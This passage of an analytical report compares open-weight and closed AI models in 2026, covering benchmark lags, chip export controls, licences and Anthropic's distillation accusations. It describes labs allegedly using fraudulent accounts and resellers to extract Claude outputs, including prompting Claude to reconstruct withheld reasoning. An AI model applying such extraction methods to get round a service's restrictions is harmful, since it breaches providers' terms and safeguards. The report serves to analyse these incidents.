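The lag in months is hard to reconcile with the gap in points. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch has also found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Applying the strict definition of lag to the scores Epoch published with its May finding also gives more than four months.

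| Open model | Released | ECI | Closed model that had already reached it | Lag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.1 months |

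Part of the explanation may be how Epoch treats near ties. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, GPT-5 scored 150.00, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89. These scores are far too imprecise to separate the three models. GLM-5.1 came out eight months after GPT-5, the first closed model at its level, and four and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, the latest one.

Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the closed models' scores were exact, the low end would mean a lag of more than eight months, and the high end would put K2.6 ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, released the month before. This comparison exaggerates the uncertainty because some errors affect all models alike, but the change from three months to four still looks too small to count as a trend.

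Epoch's *Open-weight models* page, which lists its work up to 29 October 2026, has no newer general estimate, so Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have no official ECI lag. In July the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, cited a preliminary, unofficial ECI score that put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That would make K3 typical of Chinese models, which Epoch AI says have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In two narrower Epoch results from the autumn, open models trailed by similar amounts, about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

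### Time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, the research nonprofit METR estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a skilled person, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* = 0.7, a model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The chain formula, set to give 50% at one hour, would give 84% and 6%. METR's curve gives a higher chance of success on long tasks, which makes sense if some long tasks are easy for a model and some short ones are hard.

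METR's results for Chinese open models are sparse. According to a forum comment, a Kimi K2 model from November 2025, presumably K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of about 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These second-hand figures come from METR's older task suite and need checking against METR's own data. If they are right, K2 Thinking trailed closed models by about eight and a half months on time horizon, compared with about seven on the ECI.

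Later figures would not be directly comparable, because METR (2026) has since changed the test. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR used the new suite to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. It appears to have published none for K3 or K3.1 Pro, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or skip them. The measure best suited to long agentic tasks is therefore missing for the open models whose developers make the strongest claims about such tasks.

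Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted its own trends to METR's data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's September 2026 report estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, because they are 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling behind and would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling per month.

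There are so few METR results for recent open models that their trend is probably too uncertain to support that forecast. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### A leaderboard that changes under the models

The most widely quoted gap comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which also runs AA-LCR and GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is a weighted average of test scores in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. Unlike the ECI, the index does not adjust for difficulty, so a point gained near the top of an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard test with the same weight.

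Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reports that K2.6 scored 54 in April 2026, when the three leading closed models tied at 57. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. The gap was unchanged even though K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6. On the July scale, K2.6 was therefore about 16 points behind the leader three months after its release. Revisions to the index may account for some of the increase from three points to 16.

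K3 entered in third place, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

By late November the gap was much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro, the best open model. But on 27 October Artificial Analysis had launched version 5 of the index, with two new benchmarks, three upgraded ones and, for the first time, mostly private data. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both progress by the closed labs and a switch to tests that developers can't train on as easily. Scoring K3 and Fable 5 on version 5 would help separate these effects, because neither model has changed since July.

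Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs face tighter limits on chips and on learning from American models' outputs. The article also cites a six-to-seven-month gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's estimate of that size for GLM-5.3 covers only cyber capabilities.

### Tests run by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, fits a similar model of ability and difficulty, but it fits the model to individual tasks and uses the same slope for all of them. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) converted the abilities to an Elo scale, on which V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On that scale, GPT-5.5 should complete about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing.

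CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran all the models with the same agent software and token budgets. It also hosted V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the lower results.

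Most of the difference came from a few benchmarks. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The two models were nearly level on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

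In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model at about the level of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, calculates lags from the Artificial Analysis index up to June 2026. Its lags for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are shorter than CAISI's. Among the models it covers, V4 Pro has the smallest lag and DeepSeek V3 has the largest, 9.8 months in December 2024.

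| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | about 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding | CAISI |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| CAISI's tests | about 8 months | about 6 months | CAISI |

The two estimates for V4 Pro differ by almost six months, which is more than the average lag Epoch estimates. V4 Pro is also closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index but further from it in CAISI's tests.

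The drop in CAISI's reported gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that open models were catching up, because the tests changed between the two reports. Abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, was one of five equally weighted areas in the first report. The second report's results table has no abstract reasoning test.

CAISI appears to have published no general assessment of K3 or K3.1 Pro. It and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which places K3 significantly below the newest closed models in cyber capabilities. In an August letter, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments, and asked the Commerce Department for an explanation.

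### Are open models catching up?

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed case that open models are catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks go out of date, so they divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. They measure how long open models took to match the model that began each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took eight and a half months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They find that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each era.

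The halving is based on only three eras, and the choice of starting model affects it. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because it was reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If the era started with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag would be the six months GLM-5.2 took to pass it, a smaller improvement on the earlier eight and a half months.

An open model that catches the first closed model of an era can also still trail the current leader. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading closed laboratories released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. At those rates, the time open models took to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, but the number of closed releases in that time rose from a little over two to nearly three.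 thezvi makes a similar point about K3, which he puts at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He argues that the gap has shrunk in months but that more happens in each month.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with K3, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results put K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol about equal, yet GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost twice as many tasks as K3 in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. SemiAnalysis acknowledges a similar problem with its own tests. K3 beats Fable 5 on their combined score, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products built around it.

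Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But he considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their results only to training for the tests.

Lambert's account of the market for training tasks explains why the lag might differ between fields. Leading American labs pay enormous sums for new training environments, and trailing labs buy them later at a steep discount. Open models can therefore catch up quickly in programming, where such environments are plentiful. He expects them to have more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are more private. If he is right, the lag on an index will depend partly on how many of its tests come from fields like programming.

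Results from private tests are consistent with developers training for the public ones, but don't prove it. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was about as large on CTF-Archive, a public set of security puzzles, where they scored 39% and 71%. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, also did poorly on PortBench, with 61%. K3.1 Pro trails far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench, which is public. These gaps suggest that open models have a real weakness in long programming tasks of this kind, on public tests as well as private ones.

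The large gaps also stand out because other tests no longer separate the models. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. On a saturated test, models that differ greatly in ability can all score close to 100%, so an index with many such tests will make the lag look short.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators keep describing them as catching up. Each new release encourages that description because the best open models improve suddenly on release day, then stay the same until the next release while closed models keep improving. In early November, PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* that the gap had narrowed again after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. Within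 weeks, K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

An average over many months would be less sensitive to timing. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, and K3 and its successor have no official ECI score, so there is little evidence that the gap narrowed steadily during 2026.

### Closed models before their release

All these lags use release dates, but a laboratory has a model for some time before it releases it. The lag between the laboratories themselves is:

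lag at release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. If an open model came out four months after a closed one, and the closed laboratory had waited 114 days to release its model while the open laboratory had waited one month, the closed laboratory would really be almost seven months ahead.

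The delays don't by themselves undermine the case for convergence. If GPT-4's delay was typical of its time, correcting for delays would add more months to the early lags than to the recent ones, so the gap would have narrowed faster. But outsiders seldom learn when training ended, and a lab may never release its strongest model.

Some closed models are available to only a few organisations, and including them changes the comparison with open models more in some fields than in others. CAISI tested one of these, Mythos Preview, alongside GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, about the same as GPT-5.5's 78%, so including it would hardly change the comparison for software. It would matter more on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, because Mythos Preview scored 57% there and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

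Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, which adds 12 days to the lag for anyone who wants to run the model independently. If Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, as they have so far with GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max, open models could fall further behind closed ones even as Chinese models get closer to Western ones.

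## Limited chips, and training on rivals' outputs

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best closed models even though American export controls keep the fastest AI chips from them. Some commentators credit better engineering, and others point to Chinese-made chips. Anthropic and the White House blame distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models. Labs seldom say how many chips they have, so most evidence about the shortage is indirect.

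### Where the shortage bites

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and changed the limits several times. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. He excluded the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

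The H20 is much worse at training models and reading long prompts than at writing answers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Nvidia's figure for the H20 is 148 trillion, or 15% as many, but the H20's memory is slightly faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Training and reading a long prompt depend mostly on the number of operations. Writing an answer one token at a time depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch weights and cached text from memory, so the H20 does that job well.

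Pre-training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the training run in about nine days and 10,000 H20s in about 58. Kimi K3 has 3.3 times as many active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take the H20s more than six months. A lab also needs chips for experiments before the main run, and it can try fewer ideas with slow chips.

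Reinforcement learning needs chips both to generate attempts and to learn from them, and Xiaomi's costs for MiMo-V2.6-Pro were split almost evenly between the two. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for K3. If half of them each held one training attempt of about 130,000 tokens, the length in Xiaomi's run, the attempts would total 3.3 trillion tokens, a fifth of the text used in K2's pre-training. Long tasks make the chip shortage worse because a lab may need thousands of attempts to get one success.

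A lab that is short of chips can delay a training run more easily than it can keep customers waiting. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that K3 topped WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for web programming, within hours of its launch on 16 July 2026, and that Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions for lack of compute. The weights were not yet public, so hosting companies could not serve any of the demand.

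A rough calculation shows how much computation coding agents need. Processing input takes about two operations per active parameter per token, not counting attention. The median coding turn has 142,000 input tokens, which K3 would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations to process. At 40% of top speed, as before, that would take one H20 about 500 seconds and one H100 about 75. If the server finds 90% of the input in its cache, as Moonshot claims it does, the times fall to 50 and 7.5 seconds. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them, but the H20 would still take almost seven times as long as the H100.

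*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's launch price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and its output speed as about 33 tokens per second. The paper contrasts K3 with DeepSeek's R1, which was a cheap substitute for American models. K3's higher price could be a way to ration scarce chips, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is also expensive to run.

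American companies also run short of chips. Anthropic limits how much customers can use Claude, and it raised those limits when it agreed to a compute partnership with SpaceX. Moonshot can't do the same if the rules stop it from buying chips. Money alone wouldn't help much either, although Chinese companies can raise plenty. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent.

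### Getting more from each chip

In March 2026 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said at Nvidia's GTC conference that scaling was no longer just a matter of adding resources. According to *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026), he wanted to combine gains in how much a model learns from each token, how well it handles long contexts, and how well groups of agents work together.

One of his examples was the optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most laboratories had used one called Adam for about a decade. Moonshot found that models learned more from the same text with another, Muon, but at K2's size it made some of the scores inside the attention layers grow until training broke down. Moonshot added a step called QK-clip, which shrinks the weights behind an attention head's queries and keys when their scores get too large. *Kimi K2* reports that the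 full run then finished without any sudden jumps in prediction error. Avoiding breakdowns matters more to a laboratory that is short of chips, because after each one the developer has to return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work.

Moonshot's claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 also concerns pre-training. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot compared the two designs at different amounts of compute by how well they predicted text kept out of training. K2's design needed about 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same prediction error, or loss.

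*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* instead describes the figure as model improvement for a given amount of compute, which would be a much larger claim. Loss usually falls with compute C along a curve such as:

L = E + A / C^α

Here E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. With α = 0.05, using 2.5 times the compute lowers the rest of the loss by only about 4.5%. A design that needs 60% less compute than another to reach the same loss therefore predicts text only slightly better when both get the same amount.

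Moonshot also retuned the batch size, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the amount of text per parameter for the new design. If it tuned K2 less carefully, some of the 2.5 comes from better settings. Moonshot evidently knew about this problem, because when it compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate, it searched for the best settings for each separately.

Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model, so it still needed more compute. On the same amount of text, K3 would take 3.3 times as many operations as K2, and matching K3's loss with K2's design would take about eight times as many.

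The 2.5 figure also counts operations, not chip hours, which Moonshot worked separately to reduce. It trained K3 on texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens for most of pre-training and used texts of up to a million tokens only in the final phase, where they took up a small share of the budget. According to Moonshot's Kimi launch post, an early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip. Neurohive reports that in Moonshot's tests, K3 cut the running time of a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention by 73.6%, though that gain means less if the original kernel was unusually slow.

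These gains are probably real, and outsiders can check some of them because Moonshot published K3's weights and much of its code. But the gains narrow the gap only if Chinese labs improve their efficiency faster than American labs do. A lab with five times as many chips as its rival still has five times the effective compute if both become 2.5 times as efficient. American labs can also adopt whatever Moonshot publishes, while keeping many of their own methods secret.

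### Chinese chips, and restricted ones

Meituan's LongCat-2.5, published in November 2026, is the most direct challenge to the controls. Meituan says on its blog that it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. Techkoll, citing The Decoder, adds that Meituan doesn't mention Nvidia hardware and that its example installation runs on 194 Huawei Ascend chips.

The 194-chip set-up is for running the finished model, so it isn't evidence of which chips Meituan trained the model on, how many it used or how long training took. Downloading the weights doesn't help, because the same weights could come from any hardware. LongCat-2.5 also builds on an earlier model, LongCat-2.0, so the claim covers all of the training only if Meituan trained that model on Chinese chips too. Records of the training run, including chip failures and training speed, would make the claim much easier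 to assess.

If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can now train a model of this size. They may still be worse than Nvidia's for training, because a company with enough slow chips, electricity and time can finish the same run at a higher cost. LongCat-2.5 also has less than half as many active parameters as K3, so it needs less than half as many operations to process the same text. The Decoder reports that LongCat-2.5 scored 88.4 on Terminal-Bench, just behind Claude Opus 5. If that is version 2.1, on which the leading models score nearly alike, the score is weak evidence of how close the two models are on harder work.

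Software is another obstacle, because developers have written most kernels for Nvidia's chips and must rewrite them for others. Models may do some of this rewriting. Moonshot gave each model up to 24 hours on four kernel tasks, which covered Nvidia chips and a processor from another, unnamed vendor. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Peng reports that the Chinese chip designer Biren was trying to raise about $510 million in October 2026. State funds were also putting more money into Hua Hong's production of older types of chip, which expands Chinese manufacturing but doesn't directly add chips for AI training.

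Chinese laboratories may also have obtained chips that the rules forbid. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) mentions reports that Moonshot acquired GB300s through Thailand. The article appears to be AI-written and doesn't identify the reports, so it is weak evidence. If the reports are accurate, some of K3's apparent efficiency comes from compute that the controls failed to block. Moonshot's published tests mention H20s and L20s, another slower Nvidia chip, but a company can train and test a model on different hardware.

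### What a rival's outputs can teach

A developer with paid access to a closed model can give it thousands of tasks, save the answers and train its own model to imitate them. If the tasks involve tools, the developer can also save the steps the closed model took, such as which file it opened first, what it did after an error and when it ran the tests. The developer can also use the closed model to write new tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade its own model's attempts.

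But a laboratory can learn less from a paid service's answers than from a model whose weights it holds. Suppose the stronger model has a 60% chance of reading a log file next and a 40% chance of running a test. The owner of its weights can read both probabilities at every step. A customer sees only the action the model chose, and has to repeat the request many times to estimate the probabilities. Moonshot's method for combining its nine specialists relies on such probabilities, so a service that returns only text can't act as the teacher.

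Closed services may also withhold the reasoning behind an answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This plausible reconstruction can be good training material, but it may leave out the false starts that help a student model learn to recover from mistakes.

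Distillation can't replace pre-training, because the student model needs enough knowledge and ability to make use of the demonstrations. It also can't replace practice, so the lab still has to build sandboxes and run its own reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models are now also used to train other models. Neurohive reports that specialised models from earlier Kimi generations produced the agent demonstrations for K3's fine-tuning, and that Moonshot checked those demonstrations in several stages with human help. Any laboratory with enough hardware can use K3's weights to obtain token probabilities that closed services don't provide. Researchers also share records of tool use. For *ToolSpace*, Dong and colleagues used a public collection of 1.5 million trajectories from 495 real tool servers.

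This makes influence hard to trace. If Claude's answers helped train one Kimi model and that model produced demonstrations for the next, the second would inherit some of Claude's habits even if its developer sent Claude no new requests. Another company's model that learned from Kimi would also inherit some of them.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running large campaigns to extract Claude's capabilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an alleged violation of corporate law, but in its post Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

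The last column below converts Anthropic's exchange counts into coding sessions, assuming one turn per exchange and 65 turns per session, the median SemiAnalysis recorded.

| Laboratory | Exchanges (more than) | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the laboratory | Equivalent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe rewordings | Request metadata that led to specific researchers | 2,300 |
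| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles | 52,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans | 200,000 |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, for about 1%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts each lab used, except that Moonshot used hundreds.

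Anthropic directly observed synchronised traffic from accounts that shared payment methods, and prompts that were repeated with small variations tens of thousands of times. When it released a new Claude model, the accounts it attributes to MiniMax redirected nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these observations, because the post contains no logs and only one sample prompt, which approximates the real ones. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors in some cases.

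Anthropic inferred who sent the requests, and it expresses high confidence in that inference. It says the laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Separating the two could introduce errors into the counts.

The number of exchanges doesn't show what the laboratories did with the answers. Three hundred engineers who each ran two coding sessions a day would generate 3.4 million exchanges in about three months just by using Claude for their work. The repetitive prompts and the requests for written-out reasoning are much better evidence of distillation, because engineers at work have little reason to send them. Even so, a laboratory may have collected the answers and later discarded them without training on them.

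The accusation about K3 came later, from the US government. Park quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleging "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" by Moonshot against Anthropic's Fable model. Park then cites the 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges as background, but those are February's totals for all three companies. Moonshot accounted for about a fifth of the exchanges, which took place before Fable was on sale.

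Park reports that Moonshot did not respond to questions about the allegation or about how it trained K3. Anthropic's post includes no response from any of the three companies. Moonshot's technical documentation describes K3's nine teachers as its own models, but it does not specify whether those teachers, or the earlier Kimi models that wrote the demonstrations, were trained on Claude's outputs.

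### How much distillation could explain

Anthropic argues that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it does not estimate the share. The exchange counts do allow a rough comparison with the other data a laboratory uses.

The amounts are tiny compared with pre-training data but large compared with fine-tuning data. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per answer, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of K2's pre-training text. But they would make about 52,000 full sessions, comparable in number to the tens of thousands of synthetic tool-use demonstrations Moonshot used to train K2. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem less likely to have been decisive. If Claude graded one attempt in each, they would cover a fifth of the attempts in Xiaomi's single run.

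The WorkForge results suggest that demonstrations help much less once a model has been post-trained well. By 2026 Moonshot had its own demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so Claude's answers probably added less than they would have for a newcomer. They could still have helped with tasks that no Kimi model could yet complete, because one correct demonstration can get reinforcement learning started where every attempt would otherwise fail.

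Anthropic released Fable only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. That was too late for Fable to have shaped the pre-training of such a large model. It could still have contributed to K3's final training, since Xiaomi completed a large reinforcement learning run in less than six days.

Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. Chip controls would hardly affect the imitation step, though, because it needs very few chips. Training a model of K2's size on 52,000 sessions of 200,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than a thousandth of its pre-training compute and roughly 1,400 hours on a single H100. The argument is stronger for pre-training a capable student and running reinforcement learning on the extracted tasks, because chip controls slow both.

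K3 does best on agentic work, which Anthropic says Moonshot targeted. Moonshot says the model's main weakness is research-level reasoning, and K3 scored 23.4% on CritPt, which tests that skill. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would Moonshot's decision to concentrate its reinforcement learning on coding and agents, where automatically checkable tasks are easiest to find.

Chinese training chips are the least likely explanation for the small lag that Epoch AI measured in May 2026, because the comparison included no models from Meituan, which released LongCat-2.5 six months later. Moonshot's own engineering is the best documented explanation. Together with whatever Nvidia chips the company could get, it accounts for the part of K3 that can't come from copied answers. Distillation probably helped with agent skills, at least at MiniMax and Moonshot if Anthropic identified them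 correctly, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

Outsiders could narrow the range because Moonshot published the base version of K2. A laboratory with permission to use Claude's answers could fine-tune one copy on 50,000 Claude sessions and another on 50,000 sessions from an open model, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the copy trained on Claude sessions kept a large lead on private tests, Anthropic's claim would be much more convincing. If the lead mostly disappeared, Claude's answers would have saved Moonshot some time and compute without giving it abilities it couldn't have trained itself.

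## Licences, running costs and users

When a lab publishes the weights of a model it spent heavily to train, other companies can earn money from that model. The licence determines whether they must pay the lab, and several labs have recently tightened their licences.

### What the licences permit

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.6-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. An American cloud company, for example, can sell access to GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes DeepSeek's terms as similarly permissive.

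Moonshot licensed Kimi K2 under the MIT text with one added condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Kimi K3 License keeps this condition and adds another for companies that sell "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue from other products, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

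A retailer of any size can build K3 into its customer-service chatbot without an agreement, because it isn't selling model access. A big cloud company that already sells access to other models needs an agreement even to use K3 in its own chatbot. The agreement and name-display requirements don't apply to internal use, or to anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. The maker of an app with 200 million users must therefore display the name if it runs K3 itself, but not if it rents K3 from a certified partner. This gives large customers a reason to prefer hosts that have signed an agreement.

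Metro Libre reports the same two conditions for K3.1 Pro. Meta chose a similar rule for Muse Spark Open three months after K3. According to Financial Express, a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before selling access to the model. Meta lets developers use the model to train smaller ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that the laptop-sized Muse Glimmer has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

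Like Moonshot, Mistral has moved to a more restrictive licence. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, but news.at reports that Large 4 has a modified MIT licence and that hosts need a separate commercial licence. MiniMax went further with M2.7, requiring written permission for any commercial use, according to BestHub, a technology blog. BestHub also reports that the definition of commercial use is broad enough to cause a dispute over whether programmers may use their own copy of the model for paid work.

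In the table, a dash means that the accounts of the licence mention no such condition.

| Model | Licence | Condition for selling access | Condition on displaying the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MIT | None | None |
| Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | None | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own | Agreement if yearly revenue exceeds $20 million | Same as K2 |
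| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Agreement if yearly revenue exceeds $20 million | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Modified MIT | Commercial licence | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | Written permission | All commercial use |

Someone who rents a model also has to accept the host's terms. NVIDIA (2026), for example, offers K3 on a trial service under its own trial terms and Open Model Agreement.

### From a download to a running model

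At exactly four bits per weight, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. The files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, come to 1.56. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the details that explain the difference. Moonshot stores the routed experts at four bits, in groups of 32 numbers, and each group also needs an eight-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. The attention layers and shared experts stay at full precision, presumably 16 bits. For 2.72 trillion parameters in the routed experts and about 55 billion elsewhere, that gives:

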